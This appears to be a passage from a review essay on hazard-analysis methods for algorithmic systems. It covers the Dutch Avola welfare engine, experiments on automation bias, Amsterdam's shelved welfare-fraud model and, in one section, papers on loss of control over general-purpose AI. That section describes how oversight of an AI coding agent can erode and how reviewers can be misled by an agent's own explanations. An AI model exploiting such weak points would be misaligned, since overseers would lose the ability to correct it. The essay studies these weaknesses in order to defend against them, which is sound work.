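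FMEA has an advantage when time is short, because its estimates of likelihood help a team decide what to repair first. STPA does not estimate likelihood. A team can rank its results by how serious the resulting losses would be, but two scenarios that lead to the same loss will rank equally even if one is a thousand times more likely. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has found more than older methods in every comparison, but this claim needs evidence from people who did not develop STPA.

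### Avola, a tool for welfare decisions

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines what STPA can reveal about an algorithm in public administration. The algorithm, Avola, is a rule engine that a Dutch municipality uses to assess whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. A contractor, Bizzomate, turned the written law into explicit conditions, and legal experts checked the result. Avola applies these conditions to an applicant's data and gives a recommendation to a caseworker, who makes the decision.

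The municipality publishes an algorithm register, which is meant to show citizens which algorithms their government uses and how. It contained 18 systems in use and 2 retired ones, and labelled Avola high-risk. Avola's entry listed its data sources and legal basis, described the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure, and recorded that the municipality had assessed the risks to data protection and fundamental rights. The researchers wanted to know how much of the system around Avola people could reconstruct from this entry.

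Eight people took part. Three worked on the governance of algorithms at the municipality, and a fourth was its product owner, who commissions and manages Avola's development. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the municipality. The other two were advisers at civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. Six of the eight, two from each group, joined the mapping workshops.

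Municipal staff attended one three-hour workshop, and the ombudsman and civil society staff attended another. Each participant received a large printed map, which the researchers had drawn mainly from the register entry, and a worksheet with questions about what was missing and where they wanted more detail. Participants marked up their maps alone for 40 minutes and then compared them with others for another 40. The researchers considered all of STPA too complex for a workshop, so participants worked only on the control structure. The researchers did the rest of the analysis, using the maps as input.

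Municipal staff mostly added political bodies. They explained that the city's aldermen commission both Avola and the register, and rely on risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. The aldermen report to the city council, and the national ministry and parliament are above the council.

The civil society advisers focused on technical details, risk assessments and complaints. They added complaint channels that were missing from the register, including the data protection authority, the ombudsman and the civil courts. They also wanted to know who had carried out the risk assessments, whether these still applied to the current version of Avola, and which body supervised Bizzomate. They thought few citizens would manage to file a freedom of information request.

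The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, only some youth support organisations and counsellors who could help applicants. They mostly asked questions, such as whether applicants know which data the municipality uses about them. One remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The other said their own work was about the human interest, a completely different way of thinking.

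This objection is partly about purpose. An ombudsman settling a woman's case needs to know that she borrowed money for her rent and was too ashamed to complain, and a box labelled "citizen" cannot show that. A control structure is more useful for finding out why the same thing keeps happening to other people. But a team that has never heard such stories may also choose the wrong losses to analyse. Leveson and Thomas want stakeholders to identify the losses before any analysis begins. Here, stakeholders helped only with the map, and none of them were applicants or caseworkers.

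The part of the analysis that de Troya and colleagues publish lists three losses: denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. It does not list the payment of benefits to someone who is not entitled to them. A finance department would probably have included that loss, and so might a recipient who later has to repay the money.

### From an outdated record to a refused benefit

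One of the loss scenarios begins with the possibility that the data Avola checks is out of date, a problem that an ombudsman's employee raised. De Troya and colleagues suggest that this could happen because a citizen forgot to report a change or a database had a technical fault.

Suppose an applicant's husband moved out in March, but the population register still lists him at her address. Avola applies the law correctly but to outdated information, so it counts his wages as household income and recommends refusal. The caseworker thinks of Avola as software that simply applies the law, and so does not expect it to be wrong. Disagreeing with it may also take more effort than agreeing. The researchers note that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification that quality assurance staff will check. The caseworker approves the recommendation, and the applicant does not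 get the money she is entitled to.

In STPA, the loss is the denial of benefits, and the unsafe control action is the caseworker's approval of a wrong recommendation. The loss scenario describes how they are connected. The published analysis lists opaque decision logic as the hazard and automation bias as a more specific form of it. Under the handbook's definition, both are causes, because a hazard has to be a state of the whole system. Treating automation bias as the hazard and inverting it gives the constraint that caseworkers must not rely on Avola too much, which is hard to enforce. Defining the hazard as the municipality deciding on the basis of outdated facts leads to simpler repairs, such as asking applicants to confirm their data before anyone decides.

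How an unsafe control action is classified is less important. De Troya and colleagues list nine types, whereas the handbook has four and includes actions that are too weak or too strong under "providing". De Troya and colleagues also describe a similar mistake in two ways, once as a caseworker who fails to overturn a recommendation (not providing an action) and once as a caseworker who approves it (providing one). Both descriptions lead to the same scenario. But the number of unsafe control actions depends partly on the wording, so it would be unwise to use it to compare two systems.

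The researchers worked out this scenario as a possibility. They did not observe a caseworker making this mistake or find an applicant it had happened to. Each step in the scenario is plausible, and there is good evidence from elsewhere that people rely too much on automated advice, but the study cannot show how often such a refusal happens at this municipality, if at all.

### What happens to a complaint

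The applicant can complain to the municipality. A department sorts the complaints and sends each one to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have made the mistake. If this caseworker looks again and corrects the record, the applicant gets her money.

The municipality may still learn nothing from it. Municipal staff showed the researchers the fundamental rights assessment, which revealed that nobody tracked Avola's error rate. Whoever filled in the form had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Bizzomate received incident reports, but a civil society adviser pointed out that these might be only technical logs. De Troya and colleagues conclude that staff may handle complaints one at a time and never put them together, in which case nobody would ask Bizzomate for a correction.

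Suppose the same kind of outdated record leads to 300 wrongful refusals in a year, and 30 of the applicants complain. Thirty caseworkers each correct one case, but the other 270 people still have no benefits, and next year's applicants will face the same problem. In the control structure, feedback reaches the caseworkers but not the people who could change Avola or its data supply. The municipality could fix this by recording the cause of each upheld complaint and sending the totals to the product owner.

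An applicant who is still dissatisfied can go to the ombudsman, who may want to know how the municipality checked that Avola follows the law. The rights assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them. A civil society organisation that wanted to go to court would need evidence of errors, but nobody had counted them. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola violates fundamental rights, and they acknowledge that Bizzomate may test it thoroughly even though the assessment does not include the results.

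### What the register left out

Little of this was visible in the public register. It stressed that a caseworker makes the final decision, but gave no information about the time pressure or the checks that might discourage a caseworker from disagreeing with Avola. Outsiders could not find out how staff handled complaints or which department answered freedom of information requests. The entry gave no results for the two risk assessments, only a "Yes" for each, which may reassure people more than it should. One of the researchers' interview questions quotes the rights assessment as finding that Avola lacked "proper tools" for evaluation, auditing and assurance.

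De Troya and colleagues say that they could not have found the hazards from the register alone. This is convincing, but besides holding the workshops, they had also interviewed municipal staff, obtained the rights assessment and read earlier research on automation bias. The complaints scenario, for example, relies heavily on the assessment's statement that nobody tracked errors. No other team tried to analyse Avola from the same documents without workshops, so it is unclear how much the participants added, though they certainly supplied some important details, including the outdated data.

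The final map also depended on the judgement of the researchers, who combined six maps into one and used colours to show which group had contributed what. The colours preserved the differences between groups, but a reader might not be able to tell if two people in the same group had disagreed about who answers to whom. Roel Dobbe is an author of this paper too, so it does not independently confirm the bank and public sector interviews.

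A longer register entry would not necessarily help citizens. Auditors in Rotterdam could not tell whom the city's register was meant to inform, and others have found registers too sparse to be useful or too technical to understand. A municipality also cannot publish everything, because the underlying data are private and the source code does not explain a decision without the data. De Troya and colleagues suggest aiming registers more at people who can use the details on citizens' behalf, such as ombudsmen, journalists and civil society organisations. They also cite earlier research which found that keeping a register makes organisations take stock of their algorithms and the risks, which may be useful even if few citizens read the register.

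### From written rules to learned models

Avola contains no machine learning, so the study is only indirect evidence about machine learning systems. The human part of the scenario should apply to them fairly well, because it needs only a wrong recommendation, a caseworker who trusts it, and a complaints process that doesn't collect errors. The caseworker might trust it for a different reason, though, since they could hardly believe that a model trained on past decisions "just applies the law".

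The analysis of the software itself would change more. When Avola makes a mistake, an expert can compare its rules with the law and see whether the rule or the data were wrong. A learned model has no such list of rules, so a team using STPA would have to rely on tests to check whether the model's way of making decisions is flawed or badly implemented. *RL-STPA* (2026), which concerns systems that learn by trial and error, argues more generally that the steps of STPA fit engineered components well but need reinterpretation when training has produced the controller.

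One response is to include the training process in the control structure. The people who choose the data and approve the model are then controllers too, and releasing a model without testing it on an important group becomes an unsafe control action. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents DeepSTPA, an extended method of this kind that covers the model's development and inner functions as well as its operation. DeepSTPA finds more hazards than ordinary STPA but takes longer and is more complicated. The extra work could be worthwhile for a self-driving car, but perhaps not for software that chooses who receives a marketing email.

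### General-purpose AI inside its developer's organisation

Two recent papers apply STPA to advanced general-purpose AI. Both are about loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) chose a very simple control structure, with a human controller, a system that contains an AI, and ways for the human to act on the system and observe it. They considered only the operating stage and excluded the managers and regulators above the controller, except for their influence on the controller's safety constraints.

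Even with this narrow boundary, many of the causes they found were organisational. Safety constraints may be missing because regulators have not kept up with the technology, or because the companies and governments involved could not agree on any. Managers may relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, even though that may have been luck. Staff may know they should take a system offline but leave it running because the company's revenue or an essential service has come to depend on it. In this last case, the controller has accurate feedback and understands the danger, so better monitoring would not help. The organisation would need another way to provide the service while the system is off.

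Barrett and colleagues collected these causes in a table of prompts for safety staff and tried it on one case they had made up, an intelligence agency that uses AI to look for threats in chat messages. They found the table easy to apply, but they were testing their own work. Their list of unsafe control actions is slightly narrower than the handbook's. It includes providing an action "when unnecessary", but that wording would leave out a necessary action of the wrong strength, such as braking too weakly after landing.

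*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws a wider boundary, around an entire AI developer, but includes only one use of the model. The company is fictional, and its engineers use an AI agent to write code. The control structure has three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent itself, which acts on the company's code. The researchers excluded harm to society as a whole because they feared that including it would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

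FMEA was rejected for this analysis because it is less suited to risks that arise from the interaction of parts. One of the unsafe control actions identified is that safety staff intervene too late, which can happen without any part breaking. The analysis traces this to slow decision procedures, which can delay an intervention even after someone has recognised that it is necessary, and to information that waits in a queue before it reaches the right person.

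Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. In one, they compared the safety documents that AI companies publish with what a complete control structure would require. The documents describe several important tasks, including assessing catastrophic risks, without naming anyone who performs them. They also name someone who can extend the use of a model inside the company, but nobody who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues conclude only that outsiders cannot confirm that these people exist, not that they don't.

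The other method looks for ways a sound control structure can decay in ordinary use. Staff may grant exceptions, drop checks that never find anything and leave review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each decision can be sensible, but because they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, the safeguards weaken together. Some of the Dutch public sector professionals feared a similar drift. The researchers also describe a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and then tends to confirm what the explanation led them to expect. This can happen even when the reviewer has plenty of time. A company could reduce the effect by having someone examine the code before reading the explanation.

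These findings are candidates for investigation. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they know only what companies say about their practices. They acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn a different control structure from the same material, and that they used language models to suggest loss scenarios, which may have affected what they considered. Sean Fillingham is an author of both papers, so the similarities between them are weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

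### Models whose uses nobody knows yet

Neither paper fully deals with a model that thousands of organisations will use in ways its developer has not imagined. Carlucci and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a single use. Barrett and colleagues tried to stay general, so the hazard in their table's example entry is only that "System safety constraint X" is not met. Somebody who knows how an organisation will use the model has to replace the X. For a hospital, the constraint might be that no patient receives a dose above a certain limit, and for a bank, that no customer loses access to an account because of misread data.

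A developer can still draw part of a control structure without listing every use of its model. Leveson and Thomas say that an analysis can begin with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process. The developer decides when to release a model, who may use it, and when to update or withdraw it. The developer can ask what feedback each decision would require, and how long a customer's report of a serious fault would take to reach someone with the authority to act.

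The developer cannot work through the unsafe control actions of people it does not know. "The user accepts the model's answer" could describe a harmless choice of recipe or a fatal dose of medicine. The hospital has to do that part of the analysis for its own losses and staff. It will also need information from the developer, such as notice of updates and known weaknesses, and the developer will need reports from the hospital. Both control structures can show these exchanges as arrows, even though neither organisation can draw the other's structure in full.

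This division of labour works only as long as the developer and the user stay connected. Once a company publishes a model's weights, its part of the control diagram has one large control action (the decision to publish) and almost no feedback. Barrett and colleagues argue that modelling a system can still be worthwhile when no effective control structure is possible, because it may persuade designers not to build it. They leave open whether their approach will work for much more advanced AI.

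## Experiments: people using models, and teams using mapping methods

An experiment can measure how often caseworkers approve a model's wrong recommendations, whereas a hazard analysis can only describe how this might happen. Researchers show a model's output to some people, chosen at random, and withhold it from others, then compare the decisions of both groups with the model's own. If people who see the output perform much better or worse than the model alone, the model's test results are a poor guide to what will happen in use. The two Dutch banks did not know whether this was true of their analysts, because nobody had measured what the human check added. Randomised comparisons could also show whether mapping methods such as STPA make systems safer, though such comparisons are harder to arrange.

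### Risk scores for defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk score from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% missed a hearing or were rearrested. The score used each defendant's age, type of offence, and any earlier arrests, convictions and missed hearings. Its accuracy was modest, and about the same as that of the scores American courts use. It would rank a defendant who broke the terms of release as riskier than one who kept them about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

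The researchers then paid 554 online workers, all laypeople, to estimate the risk for 25 defendants each. Everyone read a short description of each defendant, and a randomly chosen group also saw the score. Workers were rewarded for each estimate in proportion to 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. For an estimate of 30%, this formula gives 0.91 if the defendant kept the terms and 0.51 if not. The false positive rate in the table is the share of defendants who kept the terms but received a high risk estimate, using a threshold of 50%.

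| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score made people's estimates more accurate, but copying it would have been more accurate still. The more confident people were, the less accurate their estimates tended to be. Their opinion of the score's accuracy had no detectable relationship with its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw.

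If the defendants in the experiment broke the terms as often as those in the full records, someone who answered 30% every time without reading anything could expect a reward of about 0.79 (0.702 × 0.91 + 0.298 × 0.51). People with the score earned roughly that, and the score alone did only slightly better. People also had little to contribute, because they saw only the five facts the score used, plus race and gender, whereas a judge can hear from the defendant and a lawyer. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether a person can add something to a model.

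It was a better test of whether people treat a score evenly. Green and Chen defined the score's influence on the estimates for a defendant as:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

The score's influence is (t − c)/(r − c), where c is the average estimate of people without the score, t is the average estimate of people with it, and r is the score. If people without the score estimate 40%, the score is 50% and people with the score estimate 46%, the influence is 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, a difference that can't be found by testing the score alone.

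A higher score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. This small difference was statistically significant when the researchers counted every estimate separately, but not when they averaged the estimates for each defendant. People also adjusted the score upwards more often for black defendants (30% of estimates) than for white ones (22%), but race was no longer significantly related to these adjustments after the researchers accounted for criminal records and other characteristics. People seem to have counted earlier arrests and convictions twice, once through the score and again in their own judgement.

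Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tried different ways of presenting a score. They gave 1,156 people the bail task and 732 people a similar task about loan defaults. Some participants saw the form already filled in with the score, some saw which facts had raised or lowered it, some learned the true outcome after each case, and some had to make their own estimate before seeing the score. Every presentation except the one with true outcomes reliably improved accuracy compared with having no score, and asking for people's own estimate first worked best. But no presentation taught people when to rely on the score, and none removed the racial differences in the bail task. (The loan records did not include race.)

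A later experiment with the same kind of task had a more encouraging result. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people received advice under a policy that a program had learned. The gaps in error rates between black and white defendants were smaller for these people than for the risk score alone. The score had the largest gap in the experiment, even though it did not use race. People with this advice wrongly rated fewer black defendants as high risk, but missed more who did break the terms. So the interaction between people and a score can reduce bias as well as add it.

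### Doctors with language models

Similar experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

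A hospital that had seen only the model's score would have expected a much larger benefit. The trial doesn't show why the doctors gained so little. They may have distrusted good answers, asked the wrong questions or looked at the model only after making up their minds. The model also had the advantage of receiving each case as a finished description. In a clinic, somebody normally has to get that information from the patient first.

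Later trials have been more favourable to doctors working with models. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with a model than with ordinary resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither trial showed that doctors with a model reliably outperform the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other work suggesting that the benefit may be larger when doctors are trained in AI or when the workflow encourages collaboration. The trials also used different tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from how doctors and models worked together.

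A model that patients consult directly depends on what they mention. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. Moving from a complete written case to a conversation with a simulated patient changed a model's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patients had cognitive biases. For example, a patient who is sure that her chest pain is indigestion might describe a large meal and leave out the pain in her arm. The simulation involved no real people, who may be vaguer or more forthcoming than the simulated patients.

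### How often people follow bad advice

The Avola scenario depends on automation bias, and experiments have produced very different estimates of how common it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

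These numbers are alarming, but their practical importance depends on how often the model is wrong. A wrong suggestion lowered inexperienced readers' accuracy by 59.9 percentage points. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, this lowers their average accuracy by about 18 points (0.3 × 59.9). If the product were wrong only 2% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the loss would be just over 1 point. As in the money laundering example, the weakness of the model is multiplied by the weakness of the human check.

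*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which lung pathology software displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Readers became less accurate after seeing the prediction in 32 observations (0.6%), and they improved in more observations than that. Of those 32, 12 (0.2% of all observations) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

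Readers adopted 12 of the 120 wrong predictions the software displayed, or 10%, so automation bias was less negligible than the 0.2% makes it look. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the 0.2%, because it measures how often the software misleads readers across all cases. The 10% is more useful for judging how well readers would protect patients from a worse model.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a higher rate of automation bias. Medical experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw a model's advice and could revise their estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved them across an important threshold of 25%, correcting 29 wrong judgements and making 38 correct ones wrong. The latter give an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not change this rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger,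 although the researchers had too little usable data for a firm statistical test. The 7%, like the 0.2%, is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so the difference may reflect the quality of the models as much as the behaviour of the experts.

Explaining a model's advice does not necessarily keep bad advice from misleading people. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

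Over-reliance can also be hard to find outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients, in which some doctors were given a chatbot's assessment. A classifier trained to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot did little better than chance. The recorded history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. It is weaker evidence that none of them over-relied on it, since a doctor could accept a few bad assessments without changing the overall pattern of the notes.

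### A score that helped social workers protect children

Most of these experiments measured the accuracy of answers, but Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to the people the decisions were about. Child protection workers in a Colorado county must decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. Teams of about five meet each weekday morning, discuss the reports and investigate roughly 30% of them.

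The county gave these teams a score from 1 to 20 that predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. The score depends mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services. It does not use the allegation in the new report, which the workers hear before they see the score. So, unlike the online workers in the bail experiments, these workers had important information that the model lacked.

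Over 17 months, a computer randomly decided for each household whether the team could see the score. The trial included 4,681 children. Teams did not have to follow the score, but they used it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available. Grimon and Mills then examined statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower.

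The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children at risk of harm and fewer of those who were doing well. They did not investigate more families overall or automatically choose the highest scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score spared them from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had recently changed. The improvement seems to have required an accurate model, but knowing the model's accuracy would not have been enough to predict how the teams would use it.

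These findings call for caution because the result for the index is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.046) and hospital visits are an imperfect sign of maltreatment. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups appeared to shrink by half, but these estimates were not statistically significant, and only about 4% of the children were black. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this comparison relies on assumptions, unlike the one between workers with and without the score. The study is part of a research programme that one of the tool's developers helps to lead.

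The trial and the bail experiments together suggest that people are more likely to improve on a model when they have information the model lacks. Anyone mapping a system can usefully ask whether its users have such information. A bank analyst who sees only the three facts that contributed most to a score is in much the same position as the online workers, while one who can phone the customer is closer to the social workers.

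### Eleven cards in two English workshops

None of these experiments tested a mapping method. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, in *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, tried one out with 26 people at two organisations in England that were introducing or using machine learning: a local authority's adult social services department and a network of primary care practices. The method (STCM) is a workshop in which staff use printed cards to look for problems and then plan remedies.

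The eleven cards come from the researchers' earlier work, *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026), for which 15 practitioners helped sort the problems by when they are likely to arise:

| When the problem arises | Cards |
|---|---|
| Gathering input data | Data inconsistencies; poor environmental conditions; data restrictions |
| Interpreting model outputs | Hidden predictors; mismatched objectives; decision point disconnect |
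| Initiating a care action | Insufficient causal information; value conflicts |
| Several stages | Disrupted workflows; limited understanding; additional labour |

Each card describes a problem, with a definition and an icon on the front and an example and questions on the back. Participants pass the cards around, discuss whether each problem could affect their system, and place its card on a chart of severity and likelihood. They then choose countermeasures for the problems that rank high on both.

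Ten people from social services discussed all eleven cards in 105 minutes and went on to the countermeasures. The 16 people from the care network had only 90 minutes for the whole workshop. They discussed three cards in 47 minutes and did not get to the countermeasures.

The researchers interviewed 11 of the 26. Most valued the examples, including those from other fields, and preferred printed cards to a screen. Some learned things about their own system that colleagues already knew. A data analyst had never considered how many reports social workers have to read. A director realised that a wider rollout would need much more complicated data sharing than he had expected. At the care network, a participant responsible for deployment had never before discussed the tool with clinicians who used it, and their criticisms surprised him. In STPA's terms, the clinicians' feedback had not been reaching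 someone who could act on it.

Participants in technical jobs found the language clear, but others found it complex or abstract. The countermeasures came as a ready-made list in an online spreadsheet, which some could not filter and most found restrictive. One participant from the care network, who had discussed problems without planning remedies, said the session "just kind of got everyone riled up and then went away."

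Participants also did not know whether to place cards anywhere along the rating chart's scale or just choose "high" or "low", and they disagreed about what severity meant. One recalled that some colleagues had thought about the success of the project and others about the organisation's reputation. Neither is harm to a patient or client, and none of the 26 participants took part as a patient or client. STPA would have required participants to agree on the losses first.

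Reinmund and colleagues wanted to know what practitioners thought of the method, so they did not include a comparison group. Without one, we can't tell how many of the same problems the staff would have found in an ordinary two-hour meeting. The lead researcher helped run the workshops and had worked with both organisations for years, which may have made participants' comments kinder. Only two interviewees were from the care network, and neither was a frontline health professional. Two participants from social services said they had discussed the countermeasures again in later meetings, which is a good sign, but nobody followed the projects long enough to see what changed.

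After the workshops, the researchers replaced the spreadsheet with worksheets on which participants sketch eight ideas in eight minutes before consulting the list. Two participants who were shown the new version liked the idea, but the researchers never used it in a workshop. Other organisations can now download this new version, not the one the researchers tested.

### Comparing methods and analysts

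Many evaluations of such tools have a similar gap. Reinmund and colleagues cite a survey of tools for responsible AI that found researchers often test whether a tool is easy to use, but less often whether it achieves its purpose. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020), for instance, describes another set of cards for discussing the ethical risks of technology. Five groups used them in workshops averaging two and a half hours, and the researchers concentrated on what participants said and wrote.

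Researchers could fairly easily test whether cards help people notice more by giving half the groups the cards and the other half a blank sheet of paper, with the same time and the same description of a system. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a planned experiment with similar controls, although it does not compare two methods. Participants receive about three hours of training in STRIDE, a method for finding security threats, and then work for up to four hours in separate classrooms. Supervisors answer only questions about the procedure, so they cannot steer participants towards an answer as a workshop leader might.

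The number of problems each group finds would be a poor measure of success, because a longer list may contain more trivial problems or the same problem in several wordings. A method that finds more, as Leveson and Thomas say STPA does, is therefore not necessarily better. A fairer comparison of STPA with FMEA would use a system that later failed. Randomly chosen teams would receive only the documents that existed before the failure, and judges who did not know which method a team had used would decide whether the team had anticipated the failure. The failure would have to be obscure, because teams might remember a well-known one.

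It also matters whether two teams using the same method find the same things. Suppose one team finds 30 loss scenarios, another finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's scenarios. If it was equally likely to find any scenario, it has probably found about 40% of all of them, so the system has about 100 (40 / 0.4). The two teams together have found only 58. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious scenarios, which inflates the overlap. A company that commissioned only one analysis could not make this estimate. The Avola workshops, where each group added different things to the map, suggest that overlap can be low.

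Adding a second team takes more staff time. The card discussion took 17.5 staff hours at social services (10 people × 105 minutes) and about 12.5 at the care network. This seems modest for a system that may affect thousands of people, but it excludes preparation and the work of developing and implementing countermeasures. A full hazard analysis takes longer, since the three-hour Avola workshops covered only part of one.

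### What it would take to show that mapping prevents harm

Even a method that finds every important problem does no good if nobody fixes them. Neither the STCM nor the Avola workshops measured whether fewer clients or applicants were harmed afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to choose at random which projects receive a mapping exercise and then follow all the projects, including those that don't receive one.

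Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose one project in five causes a serious incident within a year, and mapping would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 200 mapped projects and 200 unmapped ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few organisations have that many projects, and the projects would differ so much that it would be hard to decide what counts as a serious incident in each.

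It may be more practical to study one tool that many hospitals or local authorities are about to introduce. Some of them, chosen at random, would map their own setting first, and researchers would compare outcomes for the patients or clients of both groups, possibly thousands of people. Researchers would need an outside measure that mapping does not affect, such as the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used, rather than the organisations' own incident reports. A hospital that has just mapped its weaknesses and set up new ways to report errors will probably record more errors, even if it harms fewer people.

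## Deployed systems: audits, failures and incidents

Until somebody runs such a trial, people who argue for mapping have to rely mostly on what has happened to systems already in use. Records of these systems can show that a weakness led to harm, which a hazard analysis cannot, but they are less useful for showing whether anyone could have spotted the weakness beforehand.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

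Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and to find real problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. Investigators can demand applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The city built a model called Smart Check to score applications, and those scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. Much of what outsiders know about Smart Check comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists.

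The model used 15 facts about each applicant. Gender and ethnic background were not among them, though the designers knew that some of the 15 might be proxies for these. The training data came from past investigations, so the model learned from caseworkers' opinions about who was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that these opinions were partly subjective.

The journalists obtained results for each group of applicants and compared four measures of fairness. For the original model, the results by citizenship were:

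| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

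Before using the model on anyone, the city tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved an investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The difference almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

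In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on real applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old procedure. In November the city announced it would shelve the project.

Part of this failure was predictable, because more than half the training cases deserved an investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the training data deserved an investigation, and that the model caught 44% of these. Suppose it performs equally well on 1,000 new applicants, of whom only 70 deserve an investigation. It will flag 31 of those 70 and about 240 of the other 930, so only 11% of its flags will be right, compared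 with 60% in the original data. The true rate may be higher than the 7% caseworkers flagged, so the real drop may have been smaller. Even so, checking where the training cases came from would have given the team good reason to doubt the threshold. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low, and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or the correction may have gone too far. Three months may also have produced too few wrongly flagged people in each group for a precise comparison. A map drawn in 2022 probably could not have predicted that Dutch applicants and women would do worse. It could have included the risk that a correction made on old cases might fail on new ones, but that would have been a reason to run a pilot, which the city did anyway.

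Amsterdam had done much of what advocates of mapping ask for. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city listed assessments of data protection and human rights, training for staff, and written instructions to prevent automation bias. An employee checked each flag before an investigation began, and a different employee made the final decision. According to an account of the project published by the Pulitzer Center, the city followed emerging best practices. These precautions didn't make the model fair or effective, but they helped the city notice the problem and stop within months.

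The pilot was also flawed because the model completely replaced the old procedure, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applicants. The register didn't give the public a clear account either. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and marked the system as out of use, but the entry still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than a staff member does.

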